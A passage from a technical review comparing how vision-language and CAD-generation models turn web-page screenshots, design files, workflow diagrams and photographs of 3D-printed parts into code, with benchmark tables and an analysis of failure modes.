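| WebSight VLM-8B, fine-tuned | 55.9 | 86.6 | 77.3 | 79.4 | 87.6 |
| Idefics2-8B | 46.7 | 80.3 | 55.9 | 58.9 | 81.7 |

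WebSight VLM-8B is Idefics2-8B fine-tuned on generated pages, so comparing the two models' scores on real pages shows how much that training helped. All five scores rose, with position and colour gaining more than 20 points each and block match only 9. (The block match of 12.3 given earlier for Idefics2-8B came from a prompt that asked it to revise its own page.) The comparison doesn't include scores on held-out WebSight pages, so it is unknown how much of the gain on generated pages carried over to real ones.

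Si and colleagues also tracked their own model's scores during training. Block match, text and position levelled off after about 64,000 pages, or 2,000 of the 5,000 steps, while colour and CLIP similarity kept rising until nearly the end. The researchers suspect that the base model could already do most of what the first three scores measure, but needed more practice with HTML to write correct colour codes. This would fit the better colours of WebSight VLM-8B, which trained on the full dataset, but the two models also differ in size and pretraining.

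People who compared the outputs on 100 pages judged both fine-tuned models to be about as good as Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision. They slightly preferred WebSight VLM-8B to Design2Code-18B, even though WebSight VLM-8B had a much lower block-match score. Si and colleagues found that people's choices depended mostly on layout, colour and missing content, and very little on exact wording.

### Real pages as training data

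Scraped pages had worked worse than WebSight as training data in Si and colleagues' preliminary runs. *WebCode2M* argues for using real pages, but only after heavy cleaning. Its team took about 500 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Software discarded pages with very long or very short code, then removed comments, scripts, hidden elements and style rules that had no effect from the rest. Six annotators rated 10,000 screenshots for layout and appearance, and a classifier trained on their ratings rejected about half of the pages.

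The cleaned pages average 5,366 tokens, about a sixth as many as Si and colleagues' test pages, but have slightly more HTML tags (184 versus 158). Much of raw web code apparently adds little to the page.

The team fine-tuned two copies of Pix2Struct, a small model pretrained on web pages, one on WebSight and the other on the real pages. They tested both on 256 real pages in each of three length groups. The visual score averages several of Si and colleagues' measures and ranges from 0 to 1.

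| Model | Fine-tuning pages | Short pages | Medium pages | Long pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pix2Struct, 1.3 billion weights | WebSight | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Pix2Struct, 1.3 billion weights | Real | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| CogAgent-Chat, 18 billion weights | None | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Design2Code-18B | WebSight | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | None | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

Training on real pages nearly doubled Pix2Struct's score. However, the test pages came from the same archive as the real training pages and were cleaned the same way. They resembled the training data of only one version of Pix2Struct, so the comparison favours real data. Testing both versions on pages from a third source would be fairer.

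The results for Design2Code-18B also suggest that generated pages are better training data than the Pix2Struct comparison implies. Fine-tuning its base model, CogAgent, on WebSight raised the score on short real pages from 0.46 to 0.75, though the gain is approximate because the 0.46 is for CogAgent's chat version. The much smaller model trained on real pages scored 0.78, and with 256 test pages a difference of 0.03 could easily be chance. Perhaps a large pretrained model has already learned much of what WebSight's simple pages leave out, while a small one has to learn it during fine-tuning.

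The paper also compares the structure of the code using TreeBLEU, the share of small branches (a tag and its direct children) in the reference page's tag tree that also appear in the output. On short pages, Pix2Struct scored 0.06 after training on WebSight and 0.35 after training on real pages. GPT-4o's pages looked the most like the originals, but it scored only 0.15. So part of what Pix2Struct learned from real pages was how their code is usually organised, which matters little to a user who only wants the page to look right.

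Output length also limited the results. Pix2Struct was trained on sequences of at most 2,048 tokens, but the long test pages have between 4,098 and 10,990. Even if it read a screenshot correctly, it had not been trained to write an output that long.

### Newer models on real pages

Later fine-tuned models started from much stronger base models, and their training data usually included real pages. *VisRefiner* (Deng, Yao and Zhang, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on examples built from about 7,000 pages from WebSight and the web. The model learned to correct flawed versions of a page, but the scores below are for its first attempt from a screenshot. They average Si and colleagues' five measures.

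| Test pages | Base model | Fine-tuned | Change | Share of the missing points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 held-out pages from the same data | 87.5 | 92.0 | +4.5 | 36% |
| Si and colleagues' 484 pages | 85.4 | 88.6 | +3.2 | 22% |
| Si and colleagues' 80 hard pages | 76.7 | 85.6 | +8.9 | 38% |

The hard pages average 251 tags, and about a fifth are not in English. GPT-4o's block match falls from 93.0 on the ordinary pages to 56.6 on the hard ones. The gain retained, calculated from the changes in the table, is 0.71 on the ordinary pages and about 2 on the hard ones. It can reach 2 because the hard pages left more room for improvement. The last column is a better comparison because it divides each gain by the distance to a perfect score. By that measure, fine-tuning helped about as much on the hard pages as on familiar ones. However, the training data included real pages, so the result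 doesn't show how well a model trained only on generated pages would do.

In *UI2Code^N*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2025) argue that even Si and colleagues' pages are simpler than those on the live web, because Si and colleagues removed external files and replaced images with placeholders. They collected 115 pages that were more complex and used a VLM judge to compare each output with the original. They also trained their own 9-billion-weight model, UI2Code^N, with further pretraining on web pages, then supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning.

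| Model | Si and colleagues' pages | 115 more complex pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.7 | 67.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.5 | 68.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 82.9 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 83.3 | 65.0 |
| UI2Code^N before reinforcement learning | 79.3 | 67.0 |
| UI2Code^N after reinforcement learning | 88.6 | 76.5 |

Every model in the table lost between 12 and 22 points on the more complex pages. General models lost the most, so fine-tuning on the wrong pictures can't be the only cause of the drop. UI2Code^N scored almost 8 points higher than the best general model. The scores appear to be percentages of pages that the judge accepted. If so, each has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, which makes the lead less certain. Newer general models have also replaced the ones in the table.

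UI2Code^N was trained on both generated and real pages, but it still scores much higher on generated ones. In a separate test, its first attempts scored 92 on generated pages and 66 on real ones. When it could compare its rendered page with the target and revise the code several times, the scores rose to 97 and 74. It scored 76.5 on real pages in the main test, so the gap is somewhere between 16 and 26 points.

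Yang and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning with and without real pages, using 20,000 examples and 100 steps each time. Including real pages improved results on every kind of test, most of all on real pages. *WebRenderBench* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with a reward for consistent layout and style substantially improved VLMs on complex real pages.

Scores from different papers are hard to combine, even when the benchmark and the model are the same. Qwen2.5-VL-72B averages 88.2 on Si and colleagues' pages in Deng and colleagues' results, but 80.1 in Yang and colleagues'. This 8-point difference is larger than most gains from fine-tuning, so only comparisons within one paper are reliable.

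### Designs that come with a file

Designers often hand over a file from Figma, a widely used design program, along with a picture of the page. The file lists the position, size, colour and text of each element and includes the images. In *Figma2Code*, Gui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gathered about 30,000 pages from publicly shared designs and narrowed them to 213 for a benchmark. They gave ten general models the picture of each page and a cleaned version of its file.

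GPT-5 produced the closest visual match, with a similarity of 0.84 between the image features of its pages and the designs, where 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.81 and the open model Llama 4 Scout 0.62. Using another open model, ERNIE 4.5, Gui and colleagues tested the picture and the file separately:

| Input to ERNIE 4.5 | Visual similarity | Absolute positioning (%) | Arbitrary style values (%) |
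|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 0.565 | 0.01 | 0 |
| File only | 0.680 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| Both | 0.692 | 2.8 | 2.1 |

The file alone gave a much better match than the picture alone, and adding the picture to the file helped only slightly. The file contains many details that a model would otherwise have to estimate from pixels, so an unusual visual style matters less.

The pages looked better, but their code was worse. Absolute positioning fixes an element at exact coordinates, so the page adapts poorly to a phone or a resized window. ERNIE almost never used it when given only the picture, but when it had the file it tended to copy the coordinates. GPT-5 used absolute positioning for 14 per cent of elements and Grok 4 for 31 per cent. Llama 4 Scout used it for only 1 per cent, but its pages looked much less like the designs.

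None of the ten models was fine-tuned for the task. A model trained only on WebSight might not benefit from a Figma file, because its training included no Figma data and no examples of using coordinates from a prompt. A designer who has the file is safer using a general model that can read it.

### Workflow diagrams in five forms

Bechard and colleagues' dataset of workflow diagrams allows a closer look at appearance because it shows the same workflows in up to five forms. Their software based each workflow on a common pattern, such as looking up records at a fixed time and then updating each one. Graphviz, a graph-drawing program, drew the original diagrams with a random orientation and line style.

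| Kind of image | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram drawn by Graphviz | 12,376 | 1,000 |
| Drawing on paper | 3,035 | 865 |
| Diagram made by a person in a drawing program | 2,613 | 701 |
| Drawing on a whiteboard or blackboard | 484 | 46 |
| Screenshot of the workflow editor | 373 | 87 |

People made almost a third of the training images, including more than 3,500 drawings on paper and boards, so high scores on the test drawings don't show that training on generated images transfers to handwriting. The drawings were probably also neater than original sketches, since the 24 annotators were copying finished diagrams.

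The table below shows the results over all five kinds of image. FlowSim, the tree-edit similarity, here includes each action's settings. TreeBLEU works much as it does for web pages, except that it measures the share of the output's branches that also occur in the reference.

| Model | FlowSim | TreeBLEU | Correct trigger | Component match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B, base | 0.632 | 0.617 | 0.088 | 0.261 |
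| Pixtral-12B, fine-tuned | 0.952 | 0.950 | 0.753 | 0.930 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, base | 0.466 | 0.416 | 0.075 | 0.239 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, fine-tuned | 0.955 | 0.954 | 0.805 | 0.934 |
| GPT-4o | 0.786 | 0.794 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.780 | 0.798 | 0.466 | 0.329 |

The two tree-based scores agree closely. GPT-4o does fairly well on both but matches few of the exact components, which suggests that it can often follow the diagram without having learned the platform's names for triggers and actions.

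All the models that Bechard and colleagues compared by image type did worst on paper drawings and second worst on whiteboard drawings. They did best on Graphviz diagrams and editor screenshots. General models showed the same pattern without any fine-tuning on workflows, so handwriting is probably just harder to read. The editor screenshots also contain extra text about each step.

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are now old, and newer models read diagrams well. In Periasami and colleagues' 2026 tests, GPT-5.4 scored 4.69 out of 5 when it redrew pictures from a set of graphs. But that task requires ordinary Python plotting code, so the score doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 would produce the correct action names for a workflow platform.

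### Sixty screenshots from another platform

On the 60 screenshots from an older workflow platform, Pixtral's results look different when compared with those of Llama and two general models. For the fine-tuned models, the two score columns show FlowSim before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Settings included | Settings ignored | Gain retained, settings included | Gain retained, settings ignored |
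|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 0.266 → 0.180 | 0.193 → 0.213 | −0.27 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.155 → 0.203 | 0.057 → 0.240 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 0.259 | 0.287 | | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.279 | 0.294 | | |

For Llama with settings included, the calculation is

$$\text{gain retained} = \frac{0.203 - 0.155}{0.955 - 0.466} \approx 0.10$$

so about a tenth of its improvement on familiar images carried over.

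The paper labels its familiar scores inconsistently. In one table, fine-tuned Pixtral scores 0.952 with settings included and 0.919 with them ignored, but another table reverses the labels. The labels for the 60 screenshots are more trustworthy because they agree with the paper's discussion of the results. Swapping the familiar scores would change Pixtral's gain retained with settings from −0.27 to −0.26 and leave the other three values the same to two decimal places.

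Llama and Pixtral both scored about 0.2 on the screenshots after fine-tuning, even though Llama's gain retained was higher. Llama started lower, so it had more to gain. Its rise of 0.048 with settings included is close to the margin of error for 60 screenshots, but its rise of 0.183 with settings ignored is unlikely to be due to chance.

Bechard and colleagues point out that the older platform also has its own logic, and that one screenshot can have several valid answers. These two factors probably account for a large part of the drop. GPT-4o was not fine-tuned on the original platform's images, yet on the new screenshots it kept only a third of its score on those images. Gemini kept slightly more. The task must therefore be hard for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models lost more, keeping only about a fifth of their scores. Some of that extra loss is to be expected, because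 knowing the original platform's names and patterns helps less on workflows from elsewhere.

But the explanation does not account for Pixtral's fall below its own base model. Both versions were given the same screenshots and scored against the same answers, so the task was equally difficult for both. The fall appears only when the score includes settings. Perhaps the fine-tuned version fills in settings that were common in its training workflows, even when the screenshot shows something else. Bechard and colleagues kept the vision encoder frozen, so the change must have happened in the connector or the language model.

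A small extension of the experiment would be to redraw the 60 converted workflows with Graphviz in the style of the training diagrams. If the fine-tuned models then scored far higher, the main problem would be the unfamiliar look of the screenshots, and if they still scored about 0.2, it would be the unfamiliar logic of the workflows. Researchers could also use the existing dataset to isolate the effect of handwriting, by training models only on Graphviz diagrams and editor screenshots and testing them on hand-drawn versions of held-out workflows.

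## From rendered objects to photographs

Researchers can 3D-print a part from a known CAD program and photograph it. Because the correct program stays the same, printed parts test an appearance shift better than real web pages do.

### What a camera changes

In the isometric view of CAD-Coder's training pictures, the camera looks down at about 35 degrees and a cube's height and width appear equal. If the camera faces the same corner but looks down at a different angle $e$, the apparent ratio of height to width is

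$$\frac{\cos e}{\sqrt{(1 + \sin^2 e)/2}}$$

At 45 degrees the ratio is 0.82. A model that treats the photograph as isometric would write a program for a block 18 per cent too short. With their edges lined up and the size adjusted as Doris and colleagues do it, that block and the cube have an IoU of only 0.78. A model could work out the camera angle from the slopes of the edges, but it doesn't need to learn this if the angle is the same in every training picture.

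Perspective also makes distant edges look shorter. If a phone is 30 centimetres from the front of a part and 40 centimetres from the back, an edge at the back looks three-quarters as long as an equal edge at the front. A model trained only on parallel projections could mistake a straight block for a tapered one.

In a rendering with one material and fixed lighting, a surface's shade of grey depends mainly on which way it faces. In a photograph, a dark area may be a surface facing away from the lamp, darker plastic, or a shadow. The outline of a shadow can also look like an edge of the part.

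The background of a photograph takes up space that the part could have filled. CAD-Coder's vision encoder produces 576 vectors for each image, so if the part fills a quarter of the photograph, only about 144 of them describe it. Detail matters for this task even on clean renderings. In *GIFT*, Giannone, Doris and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro the same kind of renderings at two resolutions, and its IoU was 0.540 at the higher resolution and 0.200 at the lower.

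Many scores ignore size because you can rarely tell it from a picture, but someone replacing a broken bracket needs one that fits. In a test from *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (2026), GPT-6 Astra rebuilt a part from renderings. The rebuilt part's outlines matched the original's with an average IoU of 0.99 over seven views, but the part was about 3.9 times too large.

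### Why photographs with programs are scarce

If each of CAD-Coder's 147,289 training parts took an hour to print, a single printer would need almost 17 years to make them all.

Developers could instead photograph existing objects and pay engineers to model them, but that is also slow. In the August 2026 journal version of their paper, Doris and colleagues cite a study of 15 aluminium aerospace parts in which engineers spent an average of 80 hours per part on CAD modelling alone. Modelling a simple bracket would take far less time, but probably still more than printing one from an existing program.

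The available sets therefore contain a few hundred photographed objects at most, and researchers use them mainly for testing.

### CAD-Coder on renderings

Doris and colleagues first tested CAD-Coder on 100 renderings from its own test set. They compared it with six leading general-purpose models as of March 2025 and with LLaVA-1.5, which has the same design as CAD-Coder but was trained on general questions about images instead of CAD programs. Aligned IoU here covers only the programs that ran.

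| Model | Programs that ran (%) | Aligned IoU | IoU with failures as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD-Coder | 100 | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| GPT-4.5 | 84 | 0.524 | 0.440 |
| GPT-o1 | 88 | 0.494 | 0.435 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 82 | 0.445 | 0.365 |
| Ovis2-34B | 83 | 0.408 | 0.339 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88 | 0.379 | 0.334 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 94 | 0.352 | 0.331 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LLaVA-1.5 generated text that resembled CadQuery, but none of it ran. CAD-Coder's ability to write working CadQuery programs therefore comes from fine-tuning, and anything it gets right on a photograph is transfer from the rendered images it was trained on.

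A score of 0.675 still leaves many visible errors. One of CAD-Coder's better results, a disk whose central hole was slightly too large, scored 0.963. On a more complex part, the model got the main double-triangle shape roughly right but left out a rectangular feature at the front.

The comparison with GPT-4.5 is now out of date. *CADFather* (2026) lists results from October 2026 on BenchCAD, a different set of rendered parts, with four views of each part. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached an IoU of 0.747 from the pictures alone, about the same as a small Qwen model trained on this kind of data (0.752). When it could also run code to render, measure and revise its part, it reached 0.963, and GPT-6 Astra reached 0.959. These models can evidently do the task very well on clean renderings, but the results don't include photographs.

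### Five printed objects

Doris and colleagues photographed their five printed parts on a wooden table. They chose camera angles close to isometric, which kept the change in viewpoint small.

CAD-Coder produced a recognisable version of most of the objects, but its results were noticeably better when it received renderings of the same parts. For the second and fourth objects, it used the right operations but got the proportions wrong, for example by making the sides of the second one too short. It did not produce the right operations for the third object, which needs several extrusions.

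Doris and colleagues attribute the wrong proportions to colour and to small changes in perspective, neither of which occurs in the training pictures. Perspective is a plausible cause, since a camera ten degrees too high makes a cube look 18 per cent too short. But the photographs differed from the training pictures in colour, light, background and camera angle at once. Rendering the five parts in grey from the photographs' camera angles would have shown how much of the error came from the angle alone.

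Five objects are enough to show that some transfer is possible, because a model that had learned nothing useful for photographs would be unlikely to produce the right operations for several different parts. But they give little information about how often programs fail to run. If all five ran, as the published pictures suggest, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, since even at that rate five programs in a row would run about one time in twenty.

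The journal version still relies on these five objects and calls for an extensive set of test photographs, although the same group had already put together a larger set by then.

### Four hundred photographs

Giannone and colleagues describe 400 "real-world images" in the appendix to their paper. According to the project's code page, *GenCAD-Code* by anniedoris, these are pictures of 3D-printed objects from the test set of DeepCAD, the dataset on which GenCAD-Code is based.

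The two models tested were both built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The first, a newer CAD-Coder, had ordinary fine-tuning on GenCAD-Code. The second, GIFT, had extra training examples made from the first model's own attempts. Both trained only on renderings. On 7,355 rendered test parts, the average IoU, with failures included, was 0.698 for CAD-Coder and 0.782 for GIFT.

| Model | Valid outputs, renderings (%) | Valid outputs, photographs (%) | Failures in the CAD software, renderings → photographs (%) |
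|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 98.75 | 97.60 | 0.60 → 1.18 |
| GIFT | 99.06 | 96.75 | 0.38 → 2.45 |

Nearly all the programs still ran, but Giannone and colleagues report that IoU was "substantially lower" on photographs than on renderings, and that GIFT scored higher than the other model however many attempts each was allowed. They show the scores as a graph and call the analysis preliminary.

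Invalid outputs can explain very little of that drop. GIFT's rate of valid outputs fell by 2.3 percentage points, which could lower an average that counts failures as 0 by no more than about 0.023. Most of the loss must come from programs that run but build the wrong part. The two models' valid rates on photographs differ by less than a percentage point, well within the margin of error for 400 images.

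### Depth and surface direction instead of colour

In *CADCrafter*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) came closer to finding out which features of a photograph cause trouble. They printed 150 parts from DeepCAD's test set in various materials and took four casual iPhone pictures of each.

CADCrafter is a diffusion model and contains no language model. It starts with random numbers and removes noise in steps until it has a compressed CAD program, which a decoder turns into commands. Its training images were all untextured renderings, but they came from many camera angles, so tilted views differed less from them than from CAD-Coder's training images.

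CADCrafter receives two maps of each picture instead of its colours. A separate pretrained model, Metric3D, produces a depth map, which records how far away each point is, and a normal map, which records the direction each surface faces. A red part and a grey part of the same shape should produce almost the same maps. Chen and colleagues also trained versions that received the original picture, either alone or with the maps. Each cell below gives the result for renderings, then for photographs, with four views of each part.

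| Input | Command accuracy (%) | Parameter accuracy (%) | Median Chamfer distance | Invalid rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 83.3 → 77.9 | 72.1 → 49.7 | 0.029 → 0.219 | 3.7 → 26.0 |
| Depth and normal maps | 84.6 → 83.2 | 73.3 → 66.9 | 0.026 → 0.062 | 3.6 → 6.7 |
| All three | 85.2 → 78.7 | 74.9 → 52.8 | 0.023 → 0.192 | 3.1 → 22.7 |

The version with all three inputs was the best on renderings, so a developer who tested only on renderings would have chosen it, but on photographs it did almost as badly as the version with only the original picture. It had the same useful maps as CADCrafter, but it had evidently also learned to rely on shades of grey from training on renderings.

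This is unusually direct evidence that surface appearance causes much of the loss. The maps don't remove every problem, since CADCrafter's median Chamfer distance still more than doubled. They also depend on Metric3D's earlier training on large collections of real images.

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned Wonder3D, a model that turns pictures into 3D surfaces, on the same CAD renderings. Its median Chamfer distance was 0.133 on renderings and 0.125 on photographs. These results help to rule out the explanation that the 150 printed parts were harder than the rest of the test set or that the photographs showed too little of their shape. Wonder3D is not a substitute for CADCrafter, because its surfaces are rough and have no editable CAD program behind them.

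A version of DeepCAD, the model released with the dataset of the same name, adapted to take images as input, did much worse. With a single view, its command accuracy fell from 77.7 per cent on renderings to 56.6 per cent on photographs, and its invalid rate rose from 12 to 53 per cent. Using four views improved its results on renderings but made them slightly worse on photographs. Extra views seem to help only if the model can interpret each one.

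### OpenRealCAD

Other researchers can't repeat this test because Chen and colleagues' photographs are not public. Sun and colleagues have since released OpenRealCAD, a set of photographs of 392 printed parts from DeepCAD. They photographed each part from the same four viewpoints with controlled backgrounds and lighting, so the main differences from renderings are material, surface texture, shadows and the camera. The photographs have no clutter, hidden parts or odd angles, and Sun and colleagues present the set as a step between renderings and everyday photographs.

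They put 70 per cent of the objects in the training set and 30 per cent in the test set, so all four pictures of an object are in the same set. The published invalid rates all correspond to whole numbers out of 117, the number this split leaves for testing.

They compared four systems, none of which is a VLM. Their own, RealCAD, uses a frozen DINOv3 vision encoder and a decoder trained only to write CAD commands. (It is separate from Chen and colleagues' photographs, also called RealCAD.) Their adaptation of DeepCAD uses the same encoder. They rebuilt the other two, Img2CAD and CADCrafter, from the published descriptions. The table again shows renderings first and photographs second.

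| System | Command accuracy (%) | Parameter accuracy (%) | Median Chamfer distance | Invalid rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted DeepCAD | 69.63 → 43.34 | 54.52 → 38.35 | 0.207 → 0.293 | 15.02 → 15.38 |
| Img2CAD | 73.02 → 61.80 | 57.20 → 43.08 | 0.226 → 0.302 | 23.02 → 30.77 |
| CADCrafter, rebuilt | 67.82 → 57.36 | 45.80 → 37.30 | 0.246 → 0.309 | 22.92 → 17.09 |
| RealCAD | 72.94 → 64.85 | 61.35 → 52.03 | 0.220 → 0.308 | 26.85 → 48.72 |

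Every system lost accuracy, even with viewpoint and background controlled. As with linear probing on ImageNet-Sketch, freezing a strong encoder did not prevent the loss.

RealCAD trained on real photographs of the objects in the training set, along with renderings altered to look like photographs, so its results don't show what a model can do after training on renderings alone. The paper says only that the other three systems used the same data splits, so it's unclear whether they also trained on the photographs. If they didn't, RealCAD had an advantage in data as well as in method. Otherwise, the performance of a system trained only on renderings could drop even more than the table suggests.

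The renderings and photographs also show different parts. The scores on renderings come from a tenth of the dataset, and the scores on photographs come from 117 printed objects. Testing the systems on the held-out renderings of those 117 objects would easily give a matched comparison.

The rebuilt CADCrafter lost more than 10 points of command accuracy on photographs, while the original lost 2 in Chen and colleagues' single-view test. The rebuilt version was also far weaker on renderings, scoring 68 per cent where the original scored 83. Sun and colleagues left out the last stage of training and wrote the numbers in CAD programs differently. The table is therefore a poor guide to how well the original CADCrafter handles photographs.

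### More correct tokens, no better shapes

RealCAD had the highest command and parameter accuracy on photographs, beating the rebuilt CADCrafter by 7.5 and 14.7 points respectively. But its median Chamfer distance was practically the same as CADCrafter's, and 57 of its 117 programs failed to build a part, compared with 20 for CADCrafter.

Its shape error is probably even worse than the median suggests, because the median covers only parts that the software could build. If each failure counted as the worst possible result, the median over all 117 objects would equal the error of the second-worst of the 60 shapes that RealCAD produced.

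Token accuracy gives every number in a program equal weight, but some numbers affect the shape far more than others. For example, a square plate might be 100 millimetres wide and 10 millimetres thick, with four holes 10 millimetres across. A simple program for it has 21 numbers: eight for the corners, twelve for the positions and radii of the holes, and one for the thickness.

| Output | Numbers correct | IoU |
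|---|---|---|
| All the hole numbers wrong, everything else right | 9 of 21 (43%) | About 0.94 |
| Thickness doubled, everything else right | 20 of 21 (95%) | 0.50 |

A system can therefore get many more numbers right without coming closer to the overall shape.

Token accuracy also doesn't measure how far a wrong number is from the correct one. These systems select each number from 256 levels. An error of one level moves an edge by less than half a per cent of the full range, but it counts as a complete miss, the same as an error of a hundred levels.

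Each step in a CAD program also builds on the ones before it. Suppose a plate should be 10 millimetres thick with a peg 8 millimetres tall on top. If the model makes the plate 20 millimetres thick but starts the peg at the correct height of 10, the peg disappears inside the plate, even though every number for the peg is right.

Sun and colleagues explain their results in much the same way. They trained RealCAD to predict individual commands and numbers correctly, but nothing in the training checked whether the whole program would run or what it would build, so better token accuracy need not bring better shapes. This doesn't fully explain why RealCAD's invalid rate nearly doubled on photographs while the adapted DeepCAD's hardly changed. DeepCAD's decoder may have defaulted to familiar, valid programs when it could not interpret the picture, which would fit its low command accuracy. In Chen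 and colleagues' test, however, an adapted DeepCAD failed on more than half of the photographs, so this pattern may depend on how the researchers adapted the model and took the pictures.

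## How outputs go wrong on unfamiliar inputs

To turn a picture into code, a model has to identify what the picture contains, work out how the parts fit together, and write code that builds the result. A VLM has no separate component for each step, but the steps tend to fail in different ways, so the output often suggests which one failed.

### Misread pictures

When a model misreads a picture, its code usually still runs. The result looks reasonable but contains a word, number or shape that isn't in the input. For example, *CADFS* (2026) reports that a Qwen-VL model fine-tuned to write CAD programs often put the wrong lettering on parts when it worked from images. The paper attributes this to the vision encoder, but the first stage of training also used images of only 128 by 128 pixels, which may have contributed.

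When VLMs misread a word, they tend to replace it with a more common one. *When VLMs Trust Context* (2026) cites a model that read a "MMOTEL" sign as "MOTEL", and mentions similar over-correction in handwritten mathematics. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, argues that VLMs read well partly because they fill gaps from context, which becomes a liability when a page is badly degraded. A model could misread an unusual product name pencilled on a page sketch in the same way. The error is easy to miss because the substitute is a correctly spelled word.

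A model can also read text correctly without recognising its font. In *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026), four VLMs transcribed rendered text correctly and named its colour at least 95 per cent of the time, but identified its font style only 23 to 34 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 25 per cent. When a model produces a page with the right words in a default font, it may therefore have failed to recognise the original font.

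### Right parts, wrong structure

In a structural failure, the output typically has the right pieces in the wrong relation to each other. The model in *CADFS* sometimes added fillets to the wrong part of a shape, and CAD-Coder used the right operations with the wrong proportions on some photographs. A web page may have all the right text but in the wrong column, which gives it a high text score and a low position score.

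Such errors can look like a failure to perceive the image even when the necessary information reaches the language model. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) asked models to count the blocks of each colour in a small object, shown from two opposite sides. People got every count right 93.3 per cent of the time, compared with 3.0 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B. The researchers then trained a small separate network to recover the counts from the vectors that Qwen's connector passes to its language model. This network got every count right for 65.0 per cent of the objects.

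So the information was mostly there, but the language model failed to use it. Fine-tuning only the language model on 800 examples raised its score to 68.6 per cent. But the fine-tuned model identified the most common colours correctly only 35.0 per cent of the time from the images, compared with 74.2 per cent when it was given its own counts as text. These images were clean renderings, and with a faint pencil sketch the vision encoder may lose information too.

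### Sightseer's invisible buttons

Some writing failures are obvious because the program doesn't run. Others produce a page that lacks things its code contains.

Laurençon and colleagues found that Sightseer usually preserved short text accurately but performed poorly on complex layouts, long text and designs far from its training data. Its code sometimes included images, text or buttons that did not appear on the rendered page. The researchers suggest that the text may have been the same colour as its background or the syntax may have been incorrect. Since these elements were in the code, Sightseer had probably detected them in the picture. A developer can find such cases by comparing the text in the HTML with the text visible in the browser.

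Errors on long text are harder to trace to one step. Sightseer accepts at most 980 pixels per side, so a page 5,000 pixels tall shrinks to about a fifth of its height, and 16-pixel letters shrink to about 3 pixels. The model may be unable to read them. But a long page also needs long code, which leaves more room for mistakes.

Laurençon and colleagues suspect that the language model was worse at writing Tailwind CSS than ordinary CSS. Their earlier model, trained on the first version of WebSight with ordinary CSS, did not make some of these errors. Tailwind is newer, so the language model's pretraining data would have included less of it. A small mistake can make text invisible. For example, ordinary CSS accepts "navy" as a colour, but Tailwind's standard palette doesn't include it. If a model writes `bg-navy-900` for a dark header with white text, the browser ignores the unknown class, leaving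 white text on a white page.

The hypothesis is plausible but untested, because the two models differed in more than CSS style. The second version of WebSight also replaced coloured rectangles with real photographs and used sharper screenshots. A fair test would be to train the same base model twice on the same pages, once with each style of CSS. If Laurençon and colleagues are right, these errors come from a gap in the model's knowledge of code, as in CAD-Coder's fillet test, and would also occur on familiar-looking pages.

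CAD programs usually fail more visibly. Giannone and colleagues sorted the invalid outputs that their GIFT model produced from photographs, which made up 3.25 per cent of the total:

| What went wrong | Share of all outputs (%) |
|---|---|
| The model failed to generate a program | 0.60 |
| The CAD software could not build the part | 2.45 |
| The result was not a solid | 0.20 |

An error message shows where a problem surfaced, which may not be where it started. For example, one misread corner can leave an outline open, so the program fails even though its syntax is correct. Unfamiliar content can also make programs fail. In *Zero-to-CAD* (2026), a VLM trained only on synthetic CAD programs built a valid part for just 61.0 per cent of the human-designed models in another collection.

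### Falling back on common values

When a model can't determine a number from its input, it still has to output one, and a value that was common in training is a good guess. Such guesses are right unusually often in the CAD data used in much of this research.

DeepCAD's format stores each number as one of 256 levels. Sun and colleagues, who developed RealCAD, found that levels 128, 176 and 223 make up 61.62 per cent of the coordinates in the flat outlines from which the software builds each part. Levels 47 and 48 make up 55.86 per cent of the radii.

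Much of this comes from the format. It rescales each outline separately to fill a fixed range and stores the original size as a scale, $s$. A square plate 100 millimetres wide and a square block 10 millimetres wide on top of it can therefore have identical corner coordinates and differ only in $s$. Level 128 stands for zero, and the far edge of a typical outline lands on 223. The midpoint is 175.5, which rounds to 176. A circle that fills the range has a diameter of 95 levels and a radius of 47.5, which becomes 47 or 48.

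To find out how much accuracy a model could get without looking, Sun and colleagues scored a simple rule that always gives the commonest training value for each type of parameter. They left out level 128 because zero is a legitimate value that their new format would not change. The rule got 26.13 per cent of circle parameters right without using the image at all. (This is lower than 61.62 per cent because the rule can't switch between the three common levels, and one of them doesn't count.)

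They then revised the format by moving the scale back into the coordinates and radii:

$$p_{\text{new}} = 128 + (p_{\text{old}} - 128)\,\frac{s}{192}$$

An outline at the largest possible scale, 192, still has its far edge at 223, while one half the size ($s = 96$) now has its far edge at 175.5. Outlines of different sizes therefore get different coordinates, and no single level accounts for more than 3.5 per cent of the values of either coordinate. The rule's score on circle parameters fell to 6.41 per cent.

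Sun and colleagues also trained the same model separately on each format. The last column of the table below estimates the fraction of numbers the model read from the image. If $a$ is its accuracy and $g$ is the rule's accuracy, the estimate is $(a - g)/(1 - g)$. This assumes the model either reads a number correctly or guesses as accurately as the rule does. Each cell gives the old format first and the revised one second.

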